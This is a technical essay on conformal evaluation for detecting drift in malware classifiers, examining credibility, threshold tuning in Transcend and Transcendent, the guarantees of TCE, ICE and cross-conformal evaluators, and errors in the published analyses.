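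For a conformal predictor, credibility is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the prediction set is empty. (Shafer and Vovk write "largest", which must be a slip, because the set stays empty at every larger $\varepsilon$.) Confidence is one minus the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the set contains only one label. In the example with classes A and B, the set contains both labels below 0.08, only A from 0.08 up to 0.32, and no labels from 0.32 on. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) calls the range of $\varepsilon$ that gives a single label the confidence-credibility interval.

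For an evaluator, credibility is the level at which the classifier's chosen label drops out of the set. The set is then empty only if that label fits best. If the classifier chose class B, for example, B drops out at its credibility of 0.08, but A is still in the set.

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) points out that very different p-values can produce identical prediction sets. For example, p-values of 0.90 and 0.04 give a set with one label at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and so do 0.06 and 0.04. Credibility, the largest p-value, is 0.90 in the first case, which indicates a typical input, but only 0.06 in the second, where the label barely passed the threshold.

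An empty set always misses the true label, so at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the sets can be empty while exchangeability and the closed-world assumption hold. If credibility is 0.01, either an event with a probability of at most 1% has happened or one of the two assumptions is false. The reference data may not be a random sample, or the new input may not resemble them, for example if it is a letter and they are digits. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* adds that a digit written in an unusual way also gets low credibility, although such a digit violates neither assumption.

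### Credibility is not the probability of drift

Barbero and colleagues interpret low credibility as a high probability that the input is drifting. They propose that conformal evaluation works because it treats the probability attached to the empty set as the probability that the data are no longer independent draws from one distribution. If the method's assumptions hold, its prediction sets at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ include the true label at least 99% of the time. An empty set cannot include the true label, so on this reading, an empty set at that level means something is almost certainly wrong with the assumptions.

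The 99% describes the method's record over many inputs, including some failures, so it can't be applied to one particular set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) defines the p-value as a probability under the null hypothesis that the input is in-distribution. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no shift, it can't also be the probability that there is one.

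Low credibility also occurs when nothing has shifted. Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 random samples of irises from the same collection of 100 flowers. With the distance from the species average as the score, credibility was 0.08 or lower 49 times. For a conformal predictor, the probability that credibility is at most $\varepsilon$ is no more than $\varepsilon$, because credibility is never smaller than the p-value of the true label. For an evaluator, this probability can be as high as $\varepsilon$ plus the classifier's error rate on familiar inputs, because the classifier sometimes picks the wrong label.

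Another difficulty with interpreting one minus credibility as the probability of drift is that it depends on the choice of score. For the iris with the long sepal, it is 68%, 92% or 0%, depending on which of the three scores is used to compute the p-value.

The probability of drift depends on two things that credibility leaves out, namely how common drift is and how often drifted inputs get low credibility. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that come from a new source, and let $t$ be the level below which credibility counts as low. Let $a$ be the share of familiar inputs with credibility of at most $t$, and $b$ the share of inputs from the new source with credibility that low. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a low-credibility input comes from the new source:

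$$\frac{P(\text{new source} \mid \text{low credibility})}{P(\text{old source} \mid \text{low credibility})} = \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi} \times \frac{b}{a}$$

If nothing has drifted, $\pi$ is 0, and so is the probability that an input comes from drift, however low its credibility. If drift is rare, most low-credibility inputs may be familiar ones. The ratio $b/a$ measures how much low credibility changes the odds of drift. If the score doesn't distinguish the two sources, the ratio is 1 and low credibility is no evidence of drift.

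An experiment by Shafer and Vovk gives a rough value for this ratio under a mild shift. The last 2,007 of the 9,298 postal digits differ systematically from the rest. With the digits in their original order and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 142 of the last 2,007 predictions were empty sets. When all the digits were shuffled, which removes the shift, 81 were empty. Low credibility was only about 1.75 times as common with the shift as without it, so a single low value was weak evidence of the shift. The ratio might have been higher with a fixed reference set, because this predictor added each digit to its reference examples after predicting it, so those examples gradually included more of the shifted digits.

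Conformal evaluation can still be useful. Comparing credibility with a threshold tuned on labelled data works as long as low values are more common among bad predictions than among good ones. The misreading does harm when somebody reports a credibility of 0.03 as a 97% chance of drift.

A confidence of 92% also doesn't mean a 92% chance of being right, although Barbero and colleagues say that confidence quantifies the likelihood that an input belongs to the predicted class. In the iris samples, the nearest-neighbour score produced 196 prediction sets with a single species at $\varepsilon = 0.08$. All 196 predictions had a confidence of at least 92% and a credibility above 8%, but only 164 (84%) were correct. The guarantee still held, since only 41 of all 1,000 sets missed the true species. But 795 sets contained both species and could not be wrong, so all the errors fell among the other 205,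 which contained one species or were empty.

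## How a conformal evaluator accepts or rejects a prediction

A single low credibility value is weak evidence of drift, but a classifier's operator still has to decide which predictions to act on. Transcend, a system built by Jordaney and colleagues, sets a credibility threshold for each class and rejects a prediction if its credibility is below the predicted class's threshold. Barbero and colleagues later formalized the method and released an extended version called Transcendent.

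### From calibration to a decision

The evaluator needs a classifier, a nonconformity score and labelled examples. Calibration has four steps:

1. Take an example that the classifier did not train on and let the classifier predict its class.
2. Compute the credibility of that prediction by comparing the example with others that truly belong to the predicted class.
3. Repeat this for all calibration examples, then use their true labels to sort the predictions into correct and wrong ones.
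4. For each class $y$, choose a threshold $\tau_y$ that puts most wrong predictions below it and most correct ones above it.

After that, the evaluator no longer needs true labels. The classifier predicts a class $\hat{y}$ for each new input, and the evaluator computes the p-value $p_{\hat{y}}$. It rejects the prediction if $p_{\hat{y}} < \tau_{\hat{y}}$ and accepts it otherwise. With two classes, the possible outcomes are "harmless", "malicious" and "rejected".

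Suppose the classifier calls ten calibration apps malicious and is right about seven of them. These numbers are invented:

| Credibility | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right |

A threshold of 0.10 rejects two predictions, both wrong, and 7 of the 8 that remain are right. A threshold of 0.25 also rejects the third wrong prediction, but it rejects a correct one too.

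The better threshold depends on how expensive it is to handle a rejection. Barbero and colleagues suggest passing rejected cases to analysts or to further automatic checks. For example, a website that looks for fake accounts could demand proof of identity when the evaluator accepts the verdict "fake", and only a CAPTCHA when the evaluator rejects it. Analysts are more expensive. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day.

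The calibration data should preferably come from a period without drift, so the thresholds separate correct from wrong predictions on familiar inputs. Using them to detect drift assumes that drifting inputs get credibility values as low as those of wrong predictions on familiar inputs. This is plausible for a malware family unlike any known one, but calibration can't test the assumption because it uses no drifting inputs.

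### Checking the score first

No threshold will work well if correct and wrong predictions have similar credibility. Jordaney describes two checks to run before deployment.

The decision assessment averages credibility and confidence separately for the correct and the wrong predictions of each class. Jordaney applied it to Drebin, an Android malware detector that made 725 mistakes on about 129,000 apps. Average credibility was around 0.5 for Drebin's correct predictions and less than 0.2 for its wrong ones. Average confidence was above 0.9 for both, so confidence would have been little help in finding the mistakes.

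Jordaney notes that an average credibility of about 0.5 is expected when most predictions are correct. The p-values of familiar inputs for their true class are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about 0.5 whether the classifier and the score are good or bad. The average for the wrong predictions is more informative.

The alpha assessment, named after the usual symbol for a nonconformity score, uses whole distributions of p-values instead of averages. Jordaney computes each example's p-value for every class and plots the values by true class. For Drebin, the p-values for the incorrect class were mostly below 0.1. Barbero and colleagues plot the p-values by class and by whether the prediction was correct, which shows whether a useful threshold exists. If the distributions for correct and incorrect predictions overlap heavily, a different nonconformity score is needed.

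An accurate classifier may make too few mistakes for such a plot. Barbero and colleagues say it is then standard to compare each example with all classes together. But the evaluator later uses label-conditional p-values, so the thresholds will apply to different numbers from those in the plot.

Jordaney also tested whether the assessments can be used to identify a fragile classifier. BotFinder, a system that assigns network traffic to families of botnets, separated correct from wrong predictions poorly for all five of its families, and its results changed greatly when Jordaney added five new ones. Drebin had shown good separation, and it still recognised 99% of malicious apps in an altered dataset. This fits the idea that the assessments can predict robustness, although the two systems faced different kinds of change.

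### Searching for thresholds

One simple method is to choose a threshold from the alpha assessment. In a toy example, Barbero and colleagues use the first quartile of the p-values of correct predictions. This threshold rejects about a quarter of the correct predictions in each class, regardless of how many mistakes it removes.

An automatic search can weigh the two against each other. Barbero and colleagues write it as a constrained optimisation problem, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of thresholds:

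$$\max_{\mathcal{T}} F(\mathcal{T}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\mathcal{T}) \ge C$$

Here $F$ measures how good the accepted predictions are and $G$ measures something the user needs to keep above a limit $C$. In their main experiments, $F$ is the F1 score of the accepted predictions and $G$ is the share accepted, which has to exceed 85%. The F1 score combines precision, the share of malware alarms that are right, with recall, the share of malware that the classifier catches:

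$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts malicious apps that the classifier caught, $FP$ counts harmless apps that it flagged, and $FN$ counts malicious apps that it missed.

Without a limit on rejections, an evaluator could get an excellent F1 score by accepting only a few very safe predictions. Barbero and colleagues chose a limit of 15% because it came to about 20 apps a day on their data, well below the estimated capacity of 80. A user with less capacity can instead look for the fewest rejections that keep F1 at 0.8 or more. Jordaney's version likewise lets the user fix either the performance or the share of predictions accepted, then maximises the other. One experiment required an F1 score of at least 0.99 with at least 76% of predictions accepted.

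The F1 score doesn't count harmless apps that the classifier correctly called harmless, so rejecting them doesn't lower the score. Rejecting a malicious app that the classifier called harmless raises it. Maximising F1 therefore favours a high threshold for "harmless", and only the limit on rejections counteracts this. Users who care about correct "harmless" verdicts need a different measure or a separate limit for that class.

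Some evaluators also put thresholds on confidence. Barbero and colleagues tried this and note that searching for the thresholds then takes as much computation as it would with twice as many classes. The Prom detector, described in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, flags an input only if both its credibility and Prom's own version of confidence are below the significance level. Requiring both can't flag more inputs than the same limit on credibility alone, so it produces fewer false alarms but may miss more drift.

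### Grid search against random search

The original Transcend tried every combination of thresholds on a grid. With 100 candidate values per class, two classes need 10,000 trials, but seven malware families need 100 trillion. A coarser grid needs fewer trials but may skip the best combination.

Barbero and colleagues replaced the grid with random search, which draws each threshold at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the best combination that satisfies the constraint. The search stops after a fixed number of trials or a long run without improvement. It works because there is usually more than one good combination. If the best 0.1% of combinations are good enough, 10,000 random trials will find at least one with a probability above 99.99%, regardless of the number of classes.

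To compare the two methods, they trained and calibrated on one month of Android apps and tested on the following 59 months.

| Thresholds | Trials | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,529 | 19,486 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Grid search | 1,317,520 | 2,187 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Random search | 10,000 | 3,259 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

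Barbero and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equally well. Random search used over 99% fewer trials, but it left 49% more false positives, a difference that the rounded F1 score does not show.

The scores in the table are also puzzling. A recall of 0.92 with 19,486 false negatives implies well over 200,000 examples in the positive class, but the dataset has only 26,387 malicious apps. The precision, recall and F1 score therefore seem to treat the 232,848 harmless apps as the positive class. If the error counts do the same, a "false positive" is a malicious app accepted as harmless, and random search produced about 1,070 more of these than grid search. The comparison also omits rejection rates, which matter because any evaluator can reach zero false negatives by rejecting every negative prediction. The experiment supports using random search to find decent thresholds with little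 computation, but it doesn't show that the results are as good as those of grid search.

### What a threshold guarantees

A significance level limits the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, so the choice of null hypothesis determines which error a threshold limits. In standard theory, the null hypothesis is that the input belongs to the predicted class, and the threshold limits the chance of rejecting an input that does belong. Barbero and colleagues reverse this null hypothesis. Their threshold would then have to limit the chance of accepting an input that doesn't belong, which conformal p-values don't guarantee.

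They also reverse the guarantee for prediction sets, writing that a set contains the correct label with probability "no more than $1-\varepsilon$" when it should be at least $1-\varepsilon$. A predictor that always returned the empty set would satisfy their version. *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments* (Pendlebury, 2021), a thesis by one of the same researchers, repeats both reversals.

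With the standard form, we can work out what the thresholds guarantee when nothing has drifted. Let $Y$ be the true class of a new input and $\pi_y$ the share of inputs that belong to class $y$. Suppose the label-conditional p-values are valid and the thresholds do not depend on the calibration data.

1. If a prediction is correct and the evaluator rejects it, then $\hat{y} = Y$ and $p_{\hat{y}} < \tau_{\hat{y}}$. The p-value of the true class is therefore below that class's threshold, or $p_Y < \tau_Y$.
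2. Among inputs of class $y$, this happens with probability at most $\tau_y$. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves this for the split method. Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain the corresponding result for full conformal prediction by running it within each class.
3. Averaging over the classes gives

$$P(\text{correct and rejected}) \;\le\; \sum_y \pi_y\, P(p_y < \tau_y \mid Y = y) \;\le\; \sum_y \pi_y \tau_y.$$

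The chance of rejecting a correct prediction is therefore at most the average of the thresholds, weighted by how common each class is. If 90% of apps are harmless and the thresholds are 0.05 for "harmless" and 0.30 for "malicious", the limit is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.30$, or 7.5% of all apps. If malware rises to half of all apps while each class looks the same as before, the limit becomes 17.5%.

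*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) notes that, with random tie-breaking, the p-value for the true class is exactly uniform within each class. The second inequality then becomes an equality. The first inequality usually remains loose because the classifier misclassifies some inputs with $p_Y < \tau_Y$.

The total rejection rate can be higher than 7.5% because it also includes rejected wrong predictions. If a classifier mislabels 4% of familiar apps, the evaluator could reject up to 11.5% of predictions even without drift.

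The limit is also a share of all inputs in a class, including those the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier recognises only 40% of malicious apps. The limit allows the evaluator to reject correct predictions amounting to 30% of all malicious apps, which is 75% of the ones the classifier caught. The actual figure is probably much lower, because misclassified apps tend to have the highest scores for their true class and therefore most of the low p-values.

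A different grouping of the calibration examples gives a more direct guarantee. Vovk's result allows groups that depend on the trained classifier as well as on the example, so one group can be the malicious apps that the classifier labels correctly. If the evaluator compares each "malicious" prediction only with that group, it rejects at most 30% of correct "malicious" predictions, but the calibration set is smaller.

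Barbero and colleagues leave the extra 1 out of their p-values, so each class's limit can be slightly higher. For a class with 40 separate calibration examples, the increase is up to about 2.4 percentage points.

### What tuning does to the guarantee

The proof requires fixed thresholds, but Transcend and Transcendent set theirs using the calibration examples. This weakens the guarantee, which holds on average across calibration sets but not necessarily for any particular one.

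Suppose half of all calibration sets are unlucky. At a threshold of 0.10, an evaluator rejects 16% of familiar inputs from some class if its calibration set is unlucky and 4% if it is lucky. The average is 10%, as guaranteed. Now suppose the search chooses a threshold of 0.10 whenever the set is unlucky and 0 whenever it is lucky. The average threshold is 0.05, but the average rejection rate is 8%. The lucky sets no longer offset the unlucky ones because the threshold now depends on the calibration set.

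The performance figures from the search also overstate how well the thresholds will work on new examples. The search picks the thresholds that look best on one set of examples, and they look best partly because a few mistakes happen to fall just below them. New mistakes will fall below them less reliably.

How much damage can tuning do? For a single fixed threshold $\tau$ and a calibration set of $n$ independent examples, Vovk shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the actual false alarm rate is no more than

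$$\tau + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds how far a sample can differ from its source, gives the same margin for all thresholds at once (for $\delta$ up to one half), so it also covers a threshold chosen after looking at the data. At $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 4 percentage points for a class with 960 calibration examples but 19 for a class with 40. A tuned threshold of 0.30 for the smaller class therefore guarantees only a false alarm rate below 49%. Vovk calls the formula somewhat crude and gives a sharper version for fixed thresholds, but rare classes remain difficult.

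Bates and colleagues build similar safety margins into the p-values themselves. In their simulations, the margins lower power on average, so the detector misses more outliers. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops simultaneous bounds on the share of false alarms among the inputs a detector flags.

A simpler solution is to tune the thresholds on one labelled set and compute the final p-values from another. Because the thresholds don't depend on the second set, the original bound holds without a margin. This requires more labelled data, which may not exist for rare malware families.

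Other systems keep changing the thresholds. *FIRCE* (2026), a framework for detecting network intrusions, recalibrates both p-values and thresholds on a sliding buffer. This helps an evaluator adapt to harmless change, but if a slow attack gets into the buffer, its traffic becomes part of what counts as normal.

### Drifting inputs that the evaluator accepts

The bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the calibration data. The evaluator may accept any share of inputs from a new source, from none to all, because the proof doesn't constrain how their scores compare with the calibration scores.

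The worst case is new malware whose recorded features follow the same distribution as those of harmless apps, so that its p-values for "harmless" do too. If the classifier calls all of this malware harmless and the threshold for that class is 0.05, the evaluator rejects at most 5% of these wrong predictions and accepts the rest. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because a threshold that rejects half of this malware also rejects about half of all harmless apps.

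Jordaney observes that malware authors often design malicious samples to be indistinguishable from harmless ones, which gives the samples high p-values for the wrong class. He raises this as a weakness of methods that test a stream using only p-values for the true labels. It is just as much a problem for an evaluator, because if the classifier picks the wrong class, the high p-value for that class is the prediction's credibility.

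*Conformal Blindness* (2026) demonstrates that a distribution can change without the change showing in the conformal p-values, even when no one is deliberately evading detection. It suggests that the split method may be more vulnerable than the full method, because its score function is fixed after training.

### Can conformal methods work when exchangeability fails?

Drift can violate the conditions that conformal guarantees depend on, so it seems strange to use conformal tools to detect it. Jordaney reports that Fern and Dietterich consider conformal prediction unsuited to an open world, in which new classes can appear, and recommend filtering inputs with an anomaly detector first. Barbero and colleagues themselves call conformal prediction unsuitable for malware classification for this reason.

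They reply that an evaluator doesn't need the assumptions to hold for every input, because it uses violations as its signal. They add that an evaluator only judges the classifier's prediction, whereas a conformal predictor has to produce a trustworthy label from data that violate its assumptions.

The first part is convincing because every statistical test calculates what would happen if the null hypothesis were true, and this isn't a mistake when the null hypothesis is false. Even when part of the stream drifts, the limit on false alarms still holds for each app that comes from the old source, as long as the calibration set comes from there too.

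Separating prediction from evaluation adds little evidence about drift. A conformal predictor computes the same p-values, and the evaluator's credibility is never higher than the predictor's. If all classes share one threshold, the evaluator therefore rejects every input that the same threshold on the predictor's credibility would reject. It also rejects some inputs that fit another class better than the one the classifier chose. These extra rejections may well catch mistakes, but many of the inputs may be familiar.

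Barbero and colleagues support their argument by comparing Transcendent with CP-Reject, a method by Linusson and colleagues that uses conformal prediction to decide which predictions to withhold. CP-Reject could not distinguish good predictions from bad ones on drifting Android apps. Barbero and colleagues attribute this to the failure of exchangeability, but the methods also differed in other respects. CP-Reject used a random forest and a score based on the gap between class probabilities, while Transcendent used Drebin's linear classifier. CP-Reject also processed each month's apps as a batch. We can't tell from this experiment which of these differences caused CP-Reject's poor results.

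The two methods also differ in what they guarantee. CP-Reject tries to return as many predictions as possible while keeping the average number of errors among them below a chosen limit. This guarantee fails if new inputs behave differently from old ones. Transcendent offers no such guarantee. An F1 score of 0.99 on accepted calibration predictions measures performance before the drift, and users can't assume that it will last.

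Barbero and colleagues expect deployed evaluators to exceed the 15% limit on rejections as drift worsens. They recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the classifier is deteriorating and may need retraining. A steady rate is less informative because malware that passes as harmless doesn't raise it.

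## Four ways to hold out calibration data, and what each costs

Holding out examples for calibration leaves a conformal evaluator with fewer to train the classifier on. The evaluator can avoid this loss by holding out different examples in turn and refitting the classifier each time, but this takes more computation. Barbero and colleagues compare four evaluators that handle this trade-off differently. One is the transductive conformal evaluator (TCE) used in the original Transcend. The three they add are an approximate TCE (approx-TCE), an inductive conformal evaluator (ICE) and a cross-conformal evaluator (CCE).

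### Twelve apps, four evaluators

Suppose the training data consist of 12 apps, six harmless and six malicious.

TCE leaves out one app, fits the classifier on the other 11, and uses it to predict the left-out app's label and score the app. It repeats this for all 12 apps, so each gets a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The evaluator sets its thresholds from the credibility of these 12 predictions. It then fits a final classifier on all 12 apps and uses only this one on new inputs. If the classifier labels a new app malicious, the evaluator compares the app's score with those of the six malicious apps. All 13 fits take place before deployment, whereas full conformal prediction refits for every new input.

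Approx-TCE randomly divides the 12 apps into equal groups, or folds, say three folds of four. For each fold, it fits the classifier on the other eight apps and scores the four left out. A fourth fit on all 12 apps produces the classifier for new inputs. With 12 folds of one app each, the method would be identical to TCE.

ICE is the evaluator's version of split conformal prediction. It divides the data once, for example into eight apps for training and four for calibration, and trains one classifier on the first eight. That classifier scores the four calibration apps and also handles new inputs.

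Like approx-TCE, CCE uses folds, but it skips the final fit and keeps all three classifiers. Each classifier is paired with the scores of the four apps it did not train on, so a CCE amounts to three ICEs. CCE accepts the prediction for a new app if a majority of the three accept it.

| Evaluator | Apps held out | Fits | Classifiers kept | Scores for judging a "malicious" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
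| TCE | 1 at a time | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| Approx-TCE, 3 folds | 4 at a time | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| ICE | 4, once | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CCE, 3 folds | 4 at a time | 3 | 3 | 2 for each classifier |

The last column assumes that each group of four contains two malicious apps. This column matters because fewer scores make coarser p-values. Suppose the classifier is so stable that every fit gives the same scores, and the six malicious apps score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. A new app that the classifier labels malicious scores 0.55, and the p-value threshold is 0.40. Under TCE and approx-TCE, two of the six scores are at or above 0.55, so the p-value is 3/7, or 0.43, and both methods accept the prediction.

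ICE's result depends on which two malicious apps are in the calibration set. If they have the two highest scores, the p-value is 1 and ICE accepts the prediction. If they have the two lowest, the p-value is 1/3 and ICE rejects it. CCE might split the scores into the pairs (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9). The three p-values are then 1/3, 1/3 and 1, so only one classifier accepts the prediction and the vote rejects it.

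The three classifiers in a CCE can also disagree about the class. In the main text, Barbero and colleagues accept "the prediction of a particular class" if enough folds accept it. The algorithm in their appendix only counts acceptances, so an app could pass with one vote for "harmless" and one for "malicious". The two versions also treat ties differently, and ties are possible in their experiments, which used ten folds. Five acceptances are too few according to the text but enough according to the algorithm, which is written for odd numbers of folds.

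### What the published running times can tell us

Barbero and colleagues calibrated three of the evaluators on Android apps from 2014 and estimated how long TCE would take. In their formulas, $n$ is the number of training examples and $p$ is the share of them that each fit uses.

| Evaluator | Complexity | CPU time |
|---|---|---|
| TCE | $O(n^2)$ | 1.9 years (estimate) |
| Approx-TCE, 10 folds | $O(n/(1-p))$ | 46.1 hours |
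| ICE | $O(pn)$ | 11.5 hours |
| CCE, 10 folds | $O(pn/(1-p))$ | 36.6 hours |

The main text gives 35.6 hours for CCE instead of 36.6, a discrepancy too small to matter.

The formulas hold if the time for one fit is proportional to the number of examples. TCE needs about $n$ fits on about $n$ examples each, which gives $n^2$. With ten folds, each fit uses 90% of the data, so CCE needs ten fits on $0.9n$ examples, or $9n$ in total. Approx-TCE adds one fit on all the data, which brings the total to $10n$.

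The TCE estimate of 1.9 years corresponds to about 100,000 fits, since one fit took about 10 minutes. The fits are independent, so 1,000 processors could finish them in about 17 hours. But all of them have to be rerun whenever someone retrains the classifier, which may be often for a malware detector.

ICE's running time of 11.5 hours is harder to explain. ICE should need one fit of at most 10 minutes, plus the time to score the calibration apps and search for thresholds, but 11.5 hours is enough for 69 fits of that length.

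The paper never breaks down the 11.5 hours. The main text describes a single fit on the proper training set, which would take far too little time to explain the figure. The ICE algorithm in the appendix instead refits the classifier for every calibration app, using the rest of the calibration set. Pendlebury prints the same line, so it isn't a slip in just one version. But the refits would probably take far too long. If ICE held out 10,000 of 100,000 apps and each refit took a tenth of the usual time, they would take about 167 hours. They would also make little sense, because the thresholds would come from classifiers trained only on calibration data, not from the classifier in use.

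Barbero and colleagues say that the running times match what the complexities predict, but only the order matches. By their formulas, a CCE with ten folds should take at least nine times as long as an ICE, but it took about three times as long. A large fixed amount of time that each evaluator spends once, such as on loading the data, could explain the smaller ratio, since it would make up most of ICE's time. The measurements show that TCE is impractical on a dataset of this size, but they are a poor guide to how the other three would compare elsewhere.

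CPU time also counts each task in full even when tasks run in parallel, and the parallel implementation of CCE finished as quickly as ICE. But after deployment, a CCE with ten folds must store ten classifiers and run them all on every input. This takes little memory and computation for a linear classifier but a lot for a large neural network.

### ICE keeps the guarantee but depends on the split

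ICE inherits the guarantee of split conformal prediction. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, stress that the scoring rule must stay fixed after training. ICE meets this condition if it fits the classifier only once, on the proper training set. Even then, leaving out the extra 1 and tuning the thresholds on the calibration data weaken the guarantee.

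The guarantee holds on average over possible splits, but a user uses only one of them. Barbero and colleagues warn that ICE may do worse than TCE because it uses less information, or better because of a lucky split.

Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*, measured how much the split matters on a set of 4,601 spam and non-spam emails. For each of eight random seeds, he trained on 3,600 emails and recorded the average confidence of the predictions on the other 1,001. Across the seeds, this average had a standard deviation of 0.109 percentage points with a single split and about 0.05 with five or ten folds. Using more folds made the results steadier on this dataset but barely raised the average confidence, which was 99.21% with a single split and 99.26% with ten folds.

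Vovk used two thirds of the training data to fit the model and one third to calibrate it, a split he calls the most standard. Using less data for calibration makes confidence vary more, and using less data to fit the model lowers confidence.

### TCE comes close to a guarantee

TCE scores every app, whether it is new or from the calibration set, with a classifier that did not train on it, so the classifier cannot have memorised the app it scores.

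The new app is still not treated quite like the calibration apps. In the toy dataset, each calibration app is scored by a classifier fitted on 11 apps, while the new app is scored by one fitted on 12. The new app is also never used to fit the classifiers that score the others. The proof for conformal p-values doesn't apply, because it requires a rule that treats all 13 apps alike.

An artificial example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose an app's score is the share of the classifier's training data that has the app's label, and a higher score means a stranger app. When TCE leaves out a malicious app, 5 of the remaining 11 are malicious, so the app scores 0.45. A new malicious app is compared with all 12, of which 6 are malicious, so it scores 0.50. The new app therefore always ranks as the strangest of the seven malicious apps, with a p-value of 1/7, or 0.14. A threshold of 0.15 should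 reject at most 15% of new malicious apps, but here it rejects all of them.

The guarantee for full and split conformal prediction holds even for a score as absurd as this one. Full conformal prediction would give all seven malicious apps the same score and a p-value of 1.

With 100,000 training apps and a reasonable score, adding or removing one app should hardly change the classifier, so TCE's p-values should be nearly valid. Jordaney makes a similar judgement about the original evaluator, which he describes as a mix of the transductive and inductive modes. He chose the mix to keep the scores of all the training examples when data are scarce. He says that it affects validity "to a very slight degree", which he considers negligible for comparing classifiers. This is plausible, but he gives no proof or measurement. Limiting false rejections also requires more accurate p-values than comparing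 classifiers does.

### Approx-TCE needs a stronger assumption

Approx-TCE adds the assumption that leaving out a whole batch changes the decision boundary about as little as leaving out a single app. Barbero and colleagues expect this to hold better for stable methods, such as linear classifiers, than for methods whose results vary a lot with the training data. Using more folds improves the approximation but takes more computation.

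With three folds, the toy classifiers that provide the calibration scores train on 8 apps each, while the final classifier, which is used on new inputs, trains on all 12. The larger training set may make familiar inputs look less strange than the calibration apps did, and the evaluator would then reject too few predictions. With ten folds, the final classifier has only 11% more training data than the others, so this effect should be smaller.

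The p-values that Barbero and colleagues use to set the thresholds have another problem. In their illustration, also with 12 points and three folds, they compare each held-out point with points used to train the same classifier. If the classifier fits its training data closely, the held-out points will look too strange. The algorithm in the appendix instead compares a held-out point only with others in its fold. This is fairer, but it can't work for TCE, where each fold contains only one point.

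Hennhöfer and colleagues describe an anomaly detection package that offers similar choices. Users can fit a detector on several folds, then either keep all the detectors or use only one for new inputs. They warn that neither option has the exact guarantee of a single split, and that using only one detector also relies on the detector being stable. The stability warning applies to TCE and approx-TCE too, since both evaluate new inputs with a classifier that produced none of the calibration scores.

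Barbero and colleagues recommend ICE or CCE over approx-TCE because approx-TCE's assumptions may not hold everywhere. Approx-TCE also took longer to calibrate than CCE in their experiment, so its main remaining advantage is that it needs only one classifier after deployment.

### How a majority vote can double the false rejections

Each fold of a CCE is a valid ICE, but combining valid tests can weaken their guarantee. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) proves a bound for votes among prediction sets, and the same argument also applies to a CCE.

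Take a familiar input of class $y$ and a CCE with $K$ folds. Suppose each fold uses a fixed threshold $\tau$ for this class. Let $\varphi_k$ be 1 if fold $k$ gives class $y$ a p-value below $\tau$, and 0 otherwise.

1. The split conformal guarantee says that $\varphi_k = 1$ with probability at most $\tau$. The average $\bar\varphi = (\varphi_1 + \dots + \varphi_K)/K$ therefore has an expected value of at most $\tau$.
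2. The vote rejects a prediction unless more than half of the folds accept it. If all the classifiers chose the correct class and the vote still rejects it, then at least half of the $\varphi_k$ are 1, so $\bar\varphi \ge 1/2$.
3. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative reaches a level $c$ with probability at most its expected value divided by $c$. This gives

$$P(\bar\varphi \ge 1/2) \;\le\; \frac{\tau}{1/2} = 2\tau.$$

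A CCE whose folds each wrongly reject up to 5% of familiar inputs may wrongly reject up to 10% overall. If the folds have different thresholds, as in the algorithm by Barbero and colleagues, the limit is twice the average threshold. Someone who needs an overall limit of 5% can halve the thresholds.

The proof doesn't require the folds to be independent. They are dependent because their classifiers all evaluate the same input and, with ten folds, any two classifiers share eight ninths of their training data.

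For an odd number of folds the limit is slightly lower, because a tie is impossible. The exact worst case is $\tau K / \lceil K/2 \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, so with three folds it is $1.5\tau$. For example, suppose $\tau$ is 0.10 and each of the three possible pairs of folds rejects together on 5% of inputs, while the third fold accepts. Each fold belongs to two pairs, so it rejects 10% of inputs. The vote needs only two folds to reject, so it rejects all three groups of inputs, or 15%.

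Real folds are unlikely to err in such an unfavorable pattern. If all ten folds made identical decisions, the vote would reject as often as a single fold. If they erred independently, each with a probability of 10%, at least five would wrongly reject the same input only about 0.2% of the time. Voting can therefore make false rejections more or less common, depending on how the folds' errors overlap.

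### Voting compared with pooling the ranks

Barbero and colleagues present CCE as the counterpart of cross-conformal prediction, the method that Vovk introduced in 2012. That method also fits one model per fold, but it has no vote. It counts how many calibration examples score at least as high as the new input in each fold, then adds up the counts to get a single p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \#\{i \in \text{fold } k : s_{i,k} \ge s_k\}}{n + 1}$$

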